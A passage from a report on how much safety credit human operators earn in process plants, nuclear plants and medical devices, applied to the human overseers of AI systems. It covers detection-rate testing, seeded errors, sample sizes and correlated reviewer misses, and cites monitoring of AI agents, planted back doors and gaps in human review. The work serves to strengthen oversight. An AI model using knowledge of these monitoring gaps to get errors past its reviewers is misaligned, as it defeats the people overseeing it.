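| Relief valve fails | 0.01 |

The product is one such accident every 10 million years. Without credit for the operator, it would be one every million years. The team chose a 0.1 probability of operator failure because somebody is always in the control room. Having someone there makes a response possible, but it isn't evidence that they would respond correctly nine times out of ten.

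The draft's list of typical values gives a trained person who is not under stress a 0.01 chance of failure, and a person under stress a chance of 0.5 to 1. If losing the cooling water puts the operator under stress, the credit could fall from tenfold to twofold or nothing.

An operator's response qualifies for credit only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of the original fault. In the example, the alarm runs on a different controller from the one that regulates the steam, so one broken controller can't disable both the alarm and the steam regulation.

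For a second fault, in the steam control itself, the team stops counting that control as a safeguard but keeps the credit for the operator. The alarm is independent of this fault, but it measures the flow of cooling water, which a steam fault need not reduce, so it might never sound. The reactor also has a pressure alarm that could warn the operator, but the team did not base the credit on it.

In an older guide to control systems, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also treats 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to act in a well-designed system. To claim 0.01, the lowest figure the guide allows, a company must take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keep monitoring them.

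Under HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (updated in 2020), a company that claims an operator's response reduces risk more than tenfold must treat the whole chain, from sensor through operator to valve, as a safety system. The chain must then meet a stricter engineering standard. HSE gives no figure for the operator's reliability and explains that the methods for estimating one need to be applied by experts and are subject to user error.

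In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, the consultant Bridges (2017) says that to earn the credit, a plant should write a troubleshooting guide for each alarm and train operators until the response is automatic, because they may have no time to look it up. Bridges also recommends that operators have more than 10 minutes to respond if they have to go out into the plant, or more than 5 if they can respond from the control room. The allowed response time should be no more than half the total time before the harm occurs.

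Bridges rules out credit for an operator who is expected to correct their own mistake, since whatever caused it, such as fatigue or distraction, may still be present. A team can easily overlook this, as one of his examples shows. Operators have to switch storage tanks before the level in one gets too low, and the accident begins when they fail to. He gives no credit for the ordinary low-level alarm, because it is part of the cause. He would allow credit for a second alarm if operators respond quickly enough and practise once a year, but by his own rule a different operator would have to answer it.

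To validate the credit, Bridges prefers drills, typically one per operator per alarm each year. The records should show that operators fail less than one time in ten. A small plant needs years of drills to show this. If it has five operators who each fail one time in five, twice the allowed rate, all five would still succeed in a year's drills for one alarm about a third of the time.

Bridges would let a plant switch to expert judgment after a year or two of drills, although he ranks expert judgment as the least robust of his four validation methods. He reports that validation has stopped many companies from using operators as a safeguard. The industry's 2015 guidelines left out most of the validation advice in an earlier draft.

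Practitioners still disagree about how much credit to give an operator's response. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some give none, while others claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy of Dow Chemical, reports that safety teams often find it hard to tell whether they are giving the right credit. Stack and Delanoy developed an assessment method to make those decisions more consistent.

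Even a careful analysis of one alarm can go wrong if a serious fault sets off dozens at once, which engineers call an alarm flood. Suppose a power failure triggers 20 alarms, and the safety analysis allows an operator ten minutes for each. One operator handling all 20 can't spend ten minutes on each before time runs out. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* lists its report on the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery as a key case in alarm handling. The 737 MAX crews also faced several warnings at once, a situation Boeing's assessment had left out.

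HSE advises ranking alarms by urgency and suppressing those that add nothing, such as a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm has sounded. This makes the important alarm easier to see. But suppression can also cause operators to miss a fault if nobody turns the alarm back on, so HSE wants controls to prevent that.

### Crews in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators pay particular attention to time. Under the NRC's December 2016 review plan, a plant's safety analysis may count on a manual action only if the crew has more time than it needs and can perform the action correctly and reliably.

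Analysts break the action into steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimate how long each takes. They may use the method in ANS-58.8, the standard on response times, but the NRC warns that the standard's time intervals may not be accurate for modern control rooms because they were based on analogue controls. Analysts then add a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single credible mistake.

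People who did not work on the estimate check it. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, the NRC examines the action more closely and expects at least two methods of checking. All the plant's crews then perform the action in a full simulator of their own control room, with the same number of staff as the analysis assumed. The simulated events should include failures of the displays and controls.

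Suppose a crew has 30 minutes to restore cooling. Analysts estimate that the work takes 13 minutes and that the worst single mistake would take 8 minutes to correct. Five crews finish in 9, 10, 10, 11 and 23 minutes. The action fails the test because the slowest crew would need 31 minutes with the 8 minutes added, even though the average time, 12.6 minutes, is within the estimate. The company must then change the design or the procedure, and if no manual approach works, it should consider automation.

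Timing the crews produces better evidence than recording whether they passed. If every crew finishes with 15 minutes to spare, a somewhat slower crew would probably succeed too, but the next crew might fail if they all finish with only seconds to spare. The requirement to test every crew also addresses the problem that one Lion Air crew's success revealed little about the next.

Simulator tests still leave some uncertainty because crews know that the session may include an emergency, and a plant has too few crews to measure how often a rare failure occurs. An older NRC report found virtually no objective data on how operators behave in severe accidents, partly because such accidents are rare. The NRC therefore also asks plants to keep monitoring whether operators can perform the action, since changes to equipment, procedures or training can make an old result obsolete, but plants don't have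 to repeat the full simulator test.

Companies have sometimes relied on operators before meeting such conditions. By November 2001, NRC inspectors had found plants that had removed fire barriers, or had too little space between backup systems, and planned to use manual actions instead. NRC staff concluded that this would require a change to the fire protection rules.

### Users of medical devices

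People who use insulin pumps at home can't practise in a full simulator every year. In the United States, manufacturers test whether people can use such devices safely, following the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The test covers all critical tasks, including rare ones in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Participants perform the tasks while observers record errors and "close calls", in which the user makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm. Interviewers then ask participants what went wrong.

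The FDA sets detailed conditions to make the test resemble real use. Participants should come from the population that will use the device, and normally can't be the manufacturer's own employees. If most users will receive no training, participants should receive none either. If users will be trained, the manufacturer should leave an hour or more between training and testing, because people forget. If participants make serious errors and the manufacturer responds by improving the instructions or adding training, it has to provide data showing that the change works.

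The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. It cites a 2003 experiment in which Faulkner had 60 people use a piece of software and compared random groups of different sizes. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and the worst group found 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%.

These percentages describe how many design problems a group finds, not how often users make mistakes. If 5% of users would make a particular dangerous error, there is a 46% chance that none of 15 participants makes it. Even if all 15 complete a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. The FDA acknowledges that the test is mainly qualitative. It is meant to find and fix the parts of the design that cause errors, so manufacturers don't have to meet a numerical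 error rate.

A small test works well for that purpose. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and so do two participants who avoided the error. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test. The first test revealed the problem with the screen even though three errors are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

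Some errors persist even when the design is clear. In another of the FDA's examples, several people skipped the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test, although they had read the warning and knew about the risk of infection. One explanation was "that's just not how I do it". The FDA suggests that such a risk may be acceptable if further changes are unlikely to help and the device's benefits outweigh it. A manufacturer still shouldn't assume that people will follow an instruction just because they understand it.

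### Shared conditions and limits on credit

| Field | What the assessor counts on | How much credit | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars under ISO 26262 | The driver controls the car after a fault | Depends on one of four classes | 20 out of 20 drivers cope in a test |
| Cars under UN Regulation 157 | The driver takes over on demand | Limited, because the car must stop if the driver does not respond | Approval of the vehicle's system |
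| Process plants | An operator responds to an alarm | Usually tenfold, and 100-fold at best | Drills, or often expert judgment |
| Nuclear plants | A crew completes a specified action | Full credit if the crew has enough time and is reliable | All crews timed in a simulator |
| Medical devices | Users perform critical tasks safely | No numerical credit | At least 15 users from each group |

Most of these regimes expect a clear signal, a specific action, enough time to complete it, and evidence from people like those who will do the job. The FAA's current guidance sets similar conditions for pilots. Process engineers are the most explicit about independence, and the NRC does the most to check that operators keep their skills.

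Tests in all these fields can overestimate performance when people know they are being tested. Realistic training and equipment don't remove this problem, because participants who expect a fault can notice it more easily. Unannounced drills would help, but a company can't safely create a real emergency. The FDA also cautions that people in clinical trials usually receive different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

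Where the evidence is this limited, a cap on credit reduces the damage from a wrong assumption. If engineers give an operator credit for cutting accidents tenfold and the operator never responds, accidents happen ten times as often as predicted. If they rate an aircraft failure as major instead of catastrophic because they expect the crew to respond, and the crew never does, crashes could be 10,000 times as frequent as the FAA allows.

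A cap can also undervalue good operators. A plant whose crews succeed 99 times out of 100 gets the same tenfold credit as one whose crews succeed nine times out of ten, unless the better plant does the extra work to justify more. That may lead a company to buy an automatic shutdown system it doesn't need. But a company that relies on the higher success rate without evidence may discover only in an emergency that its crews are no better than average.

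## What evidence would justify relying on a human overseer of AI?

Process plants drill their operators and nuclear plants time their crews, but companies that use AI have no established way to test the people who oversee it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor could work through a checklist, or researchers could measure whether overseers catch errors.

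### Checklists and measurements

The sample checklist from Langer and colleagues covers whether an overseer knows she tends to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An auditor can check these points quickly, and finding that a stop button is missing is useful. But regulators could always add more items, such as overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) applies the checklist approach to hiring software. Its guiding questions include whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking by hand. An employer can truthfully answer yes to both without knowing how many bad rankings its staff have corrected. Another question is how the frequency of monitoring ensures that overseers detect anomalies accurately and in time, which the employer would need measurements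 to answer properly.

Langer and colleagues suggest measuring oversight by having overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Such studies require money and people trained in experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist gives no clear result.

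That order suits a duty to provide oversight but suits response credit badly, because a perfect checklist score is a clear result that does not measure the detection rate. A company that takes no credit for its overseers could stop at the checklist, but one that relaxes another safeguard because of them should have to run the test.

Gaube and colleagues offer a more thorough documentation template, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. An organisation describes the task, the AI system and its users. It then sets out who oversees them, with what tools and authority, and how they monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene. It repeats this for three layers of oversight. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects individual reports in real time, developers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer enforces the rules.

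Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A detection test could miss this risk if it examined the overseers separately. But a completed template describes how oversight should work, and they list evaluating its effectiveness as an unsolved problem.

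### What the overseer has to achieve

Before testing anyone, a company should write down what it counts on the overseer to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding roles: taking over when the AI system fails, finding and overriding individual errors, and working with the system so well that together they outperform either alone. A company that claims credit for catching individual errors needs a detection rate, which it can't get from evidence that people can take over after a breakdown.

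Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show how to turn such a claim into a number. In their main example, an AI agent reviews a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. The agent also states its confidence. If its confidence is high enough, the hospital accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The share of cases that end with the right answer is

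R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share that the hospital accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose the hospital accepts 70% of answers without review, and 90% of those are right. The accepted answers contribute 63 percentage points toward the hospital's target of 92% correct overall. Clinicians must supply the other 29 from the 30% of cases they review, so they have to get about 97% of those right. Chatrath and colleagues call this required accuracy the break-even value and recommend reporting it with the result. The hospital can then test whether its clinicians reach it. The plan may already be clearly unrealistic before any test, because clinicians receive the cases the agent was least sure about.

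Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can require very different amounts of human review. In a comparison of 16 agents on 750 cases, one agent was right 72.8% of the time on its own and another 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. If nobody has measured the clinicians' success, the framework allows an assumed value, but the conclusion then holds only if real clinicians do as well.

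The company also needs a list of the errors it expects the overseer to catch. It can draw on past failures, the developer's account of the system's weaknesses, and an analysis of which mistakes would do the most harm. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows why the company should measure the catch rate for each type of error separately, although the study tested AI reviewers rather than people. Researchers inserted errors into scientific papers, and one AI reviewer caught 53% of the numerical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. Its overall rate was 41%, more than four times its rate for citation errors. Most systems also caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, so a tester who plants only blatant errors will overestimate how well the overseer catches errors in general.

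### Testing the job as people do it

The test should use the people who will do the job, with the workload they will have. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Others looked for borderline cases or for the kinds of answer the system was likely to misjudge. Participants given two hours would have worked differently.

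A test of the overseer should present planted errors with everything that would accompany them in use. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left those accompaniments out. If a coding agent's faulty changes usually pass the automated tests and come with a confident explanation, the planted changes should too. The test should also include ordinary distractions, such as messages from colleagues and a daily output target.

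Some errors never reach a human reviewer. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's reports that its monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which people review about 50. A company could measure those reviewers' judgment by giving them flawed records, but it must also measure how often flawed records reach them.

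Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout AI agents' activity, such as code with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the automated and the human reviewers. Their employer, Apollo Research, has run such tests on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues say nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

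The tester should record four results:

- the detection rate for each type of error
- the false override rate
- the time from the first sign of the error to the completed correction
- whether the correction prevented the harm

Logging what overseers do or asking how confident they feel is easier than measuring how many errors they catch, but it can mislead. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

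The number of corrections is also hard to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, but cautions that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. Reviewers may be correcting outputs that were right. Testers can compare two groups of reviewers fairly by measuring their detection rates at the same false override rate, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) does in its model.

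Response time should be measured until the correction takes effect. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the breach within 18 minutes, but Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying the run ended 2.5 hours after that. The full response therefore took nearly three hours.

A good average time may also hide slow reviews when many alerts arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's reported rate of 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years. The company would surely assign more reviewers, but only a test with a sudden rush of alerts could show whether they would be fast enough.

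If overseers do badly, the tester should find out which step between the failure and its correction went wrong. A radiologist who never looked at the corner of the scan that showed a bleed needs a different remedy from one who saw the bleed but couldn't change the report.

Chatrath and colleagues recommend setting the target and fixing every detail of the oversight arrangement before anyone sees the final test results. If the arrangement fails, the company can't keep adjusting the confidence threshold until it passes on the same cases. It has to test the revised arrangement on new ones. A change to the staff, the workload or the model also calls for a test on new cases, since a new version of the model may make mistakes that the old test didn't contain.

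### How many errors a test needs

If an overseer's true detection rate is d, and her chance of catching each error doesn't depend on the others, she catches all of n errors with probability dⁿ. To find the lowest detection rate that fits a perfect score at the usual 95% confidence level, one sets this probability to 5%:

lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty errors, all caught, therefore support a detection rate of at least 86%, as they did for the 20 drivers in a car test.

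| Errors shown, all caught | Detection rate is at least | Missed errors fall by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 7 times |
| 29 | 90% | 10 times |
| 59 | 95% | 20 times |
| 299 | 99% | 100 times |

The last column converts the detection rate into the kind of credit process engineers use. Credit for a tenfold reduction requires catching 29 out of 29 errors, and credit for a hundredfold reduction requires catching 299 out of 299.

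If the overseer misses some errors, the test needs to include more of them. A test supports a detection rate of 90% if she misses one error out of 46 or two out of 61. If she catches 70 out of 100, it supports a rate of about 62%. Each type of error needs its own test, so a hospital that lists five types and wants to show a 95% detection rate for each needs at least 295 planted errors.

Testers need a separate sample to measure false overrides, in which an overseer rejects a correct output. To show that this happens for fewer than 1% of correct outputs, a tester must see overseers accept 299 correct outputs in a row. Most outputs in a realistic test are correct, so the test usually provides this sample without extra trials.

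The formula applies only to independent trials, and many errors shown to one person are not independent. Suppose 80% of a company's engineers catch every planted fault and the other 20% catch half, so on average they catch 90%. If the company tests one engineer on 59 faults, it has an 80% chance of picking someone who catches them all. It would then conclude that its engineers catch at least 95% of faults, although it tested only one of them. Showing one fault to 59 engineers is also unreliable, because that fault may be unusually easy.

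Statisticians allow for this by estimating an effective sample size:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of trials, m is the number per reviewer, and r is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. If ten reviewers each see 30 errors and r is 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. Testing 30 reviewers on ten errors each would raise that to about 158. Chatrath and colleagues apply the same principle to cases, grouping them by patient or site when several come from the same source. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* calculates its margins of error by resampling whole papers, because errors in the same paper may be similarly hard to find.

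### When errors are rare

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a tester who waits for 59 real errors has to watch people review about 59,000 outputs. At two minutes each, that takes nearly 2,000 hours. If the tester plants errors in 1% of outputs, 5,900 reviews are enough and the time falls to about 200 hours.

But seeding also raises the error prevalence reviewers face from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a false override, the reviewer with a d′ of 2.17 would catch about 51% of errors in ordinary work and about 87% during the test, assuming she always uses the best threshold for the error rate she faces.

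*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an even sharper effect in an AI reviewer. The researcher told the model how long each check took and how much time a missed error would lose. By those figures, checking every line saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near that rate. People may respond more gradually, but reviewers who check outputs in a test where 10% are wrong could still stop checking when only 0.1% are.

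A tester can partly correct for this by watching the false override rate. In the example, the reviewer wrongly rejects about 15% of correct outputs during the test but only 1.6% in ordinary weeks. The ordinary figure is easy to obtain, because nearly all outputs are then correct and almost everything she rejects is a false override. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives her ordinary detection rate:

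z(detection rate) = d′ + z(false override rate) = 2.17 − 2.14 = 0.03

This corresponds to a detection rate of about 51%. The correction assumes that she pays equally close attention in both periods. If she pays less attention when errors are rare, her true rate is even lower, so the corrected figure is better treated as an upper estimate.

Another approach is to test at several error rates, such as 4%, 2% and 1%, and see how quickly detection falls as errors become rarer. The tester still has to guess what happens at 0.1%, but a steep fall would at least be a reason not to use the test result without adjustment.

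The most direct solution is to keep planting errors permanently. If 1% of outputs always contain planted errors, reviewers' ordinary work has the same error rate as the test, so their detection rate is measured under the conditions in which they look for real errors. Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

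Permanent seeding works only if reviewers can't distinguish the planted errors and somebody reliably removes them before they do harm. Even then, Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio that can reveal this:

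ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 50% of the system's own, ρ is 2.5, so the seeded test understates their miss rate on real errors by that factor. To calculate ρ, a company needs a collection of real errors from past use to show to reviewers who haven't seen them.

A company can also have specialists re-examine a sample of outputs that reviewers approved. If the specialists caught every error, finding none in 59 outputs would show that fewer than 5% were wrong. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar calculation for people who look for violations in records of AI agents' work. If they notice 80% of the violations, the sample has to grow to about 75. At that rate, specialists would have to examine about 3,700 approved outputs and find no errors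 to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

### Errors that every reviewer misses

Companies often add a second reviewer to make up for the weaknesses of the first. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. But suppose 20% of errors are invisible to anyone, perhaps because the screen omits the necessary information. Each reviewer then misses those 20% and one in eight of the rest, which still adds up to 30%. Together they miss

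0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² = 0.2125

or about 21% of all errors. A third reviewer would reduce this only to about 20%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss fewer than 3%. Testing each person separately can't reveal the difference, because everyone's miss rate is 30% in both cases.

Ghanem uses a general version of this calculation that software researchers developed decades ago. The chance that two checks both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. In the example, the product is 0.09 and the covariance is 0.1225, so the chance that both reviewers fail is 0.2125, more than twice what it would be if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far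 more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ghanem is mainly concerned about AI models that check the work of similar models, but he notes that people also lose their independence if they read the machine's output first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore consider giving the second radiologist the original scan without the software's finding.

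In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, so the combined systems may also have objected to much that was correct. People might do better on omissions, but a test of a human overseer should include some, because the reviewer has to notice that information is missing without any incorrect text to point to it.

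To measure how much a second reviewer adds, a company has to show both reviewers the same errors and count the ones they both miss. If each reviewer misses 30 of 100 errors, and their misses are independent, about nine errors should get past both. If 21 do, the second reviewer caught only nine of the 30 errors that the first missed.

### Errors that are hard to define or to see

Some errors have no agreed definition. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, the provider and the employer could disagree about whether a shortlist was fair, and lawmakers and courts may apply other standards. Baum and Laux see a similar obstacle to setting thresholds for effective oversight, because "safe enough" has no objective definition.

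A panel can label the test cases before the overseers see them. If its members agree on 70 rankings out of 100, the employer can measure how well overseers catch errors in those 70 and report the other 30 as disputed, though the result supports crediting overseers only in clear cases. Testers can also show overseers the same application twice, some weeks apart, with only the applicant's sex changed. An overseer who approves one version and rejects the other is probably being unfair under almost any standard, but an overseer who treats both alike may still be applying an unfair rule consistently.

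Other outputs have a right answer that the overseer can't work out. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), which would take one person roughly 4,000 years to read. Nobody can review that much work line by line, but software can check a formal proof.

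People still have to confirm that the software is checking the right statement. Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over the specification because a mistake in it can pass every automated check. A safety case could then claim credit for a person who compares a one-page statement with the original problem, which is a testable task.

Most complex work has no such proof. Even when a program is too complicated for reviewers to follow, a tester can plant a flaw in it and check whether they find it, because the tester knows where the flaw is. Reviewers who miss it should get no credit for finding flaws of that kind. If they find it, the result applies only to flaws that a tester knew how to create, and a more capable AI system might produce others.

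### The cost of testing

Seeding adds little reading time. The hospital with five types of error needs 295 planted errors, or 29,500 reviews if it seeds 1% of outputs, but its radiologists would have done almost all of those reviews anyway. At two minutes each, the planted errors add about ten hours of reading. Creating realistic errors, removing them safely and analysing the results will probably take more work.

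The test may take too long, however. A department that reviews 500 scans a day would need 59 working days, or nearly three months. If the developer updates the software every three months, each version would be replaced soon after its test ended. The hospital could start with the most harmful errors, accept a less precise result, or ask the developer for fewer updates. It could also ask whether an update changes the software's errors enough to require a full test, but it would need evidence for that too.

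Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance could keep small organisations from using AI, because they lack specialist staff. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards. A provider could help small organisations by running one large test with staff from many customers. Each customer would then have to show that its own workload, training and screens match those in the test, and run a smaller check.

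Planted errors burden reviewers too. Participants in the grading workshops wanted to contribute something meaningful, and people may resent spending time on invented errors. Telling reviewers soon afterwards what they missed could make the exercise more useful to them, but it may also teach them to recognize planted errors, so the tester would have to keep changing the errors.

### What to do without evidence

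Many organisations will put people in charge of AI before testing how well those people can oversee it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in its field. It cites only one directly relevant result, from a sample of ten, in which expert reviewers accepted fabricated threat reports as genuine as often as they accepted authentic ones.

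The safest default is to claim no credit for the overseer. The company assesses the system as if nobody were watching and makes the other safeguards strong enough for that case. It can still employ the overseer, and any errors she catches make the system safer than the assessment assumed. The European Commission's draft guidelines take a small step in this direction. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), they state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn the output. A stricter rule would also keep the system in that class when nobody has shown that the person catches errors.

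Capping the credit is more generous. Process plants often allow a tenfold reduction in risk for an operator who answers an alarm, but that would be far too much for most of the human overseers of AI whom researchers have tested. An overseer who catches a share d of errors reduces the number that get through by a factor of 1 / (1 − d), so a tenfold reduction requires catching 90% of them. The clinicians who read knee scans achieved a threefold reduction, but the factor was only 1.25 for the inexperienced radiologists who rated mammograms and about 1.16 for the testers of Anthropic's coding agent.

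Even a twofold cap would therefore have been too high in some settings. A cap makes sense when there is some evidence from a similar task but not enough for a full claim; without any such evidence, the capped figure is still a guess.

A company can also design the system so that a missed error does limited harm. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails that developers set before deployment. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. The company could limit each payment to £500 and all payments to £5,000 a day, and hold payments to new recipients for 24 hours. It would then lose at most £500 if the overseer missed one fraudulent invoice, and at most £5,000 if she missed every one for a day. The delay also gives her, or a supplier whose bank details somebody has changed, more time to notice the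 fraud.

These limits hold up legitimate payments, so the company will want to relax them as the agent proves reliable. A long run of correct payments is evidence about the agent, but it doesn't show that the overseer would catch a wrong one. So if the company cites her oversight to justify a higher limit, it should first plant some false invoices and see how many she stops.
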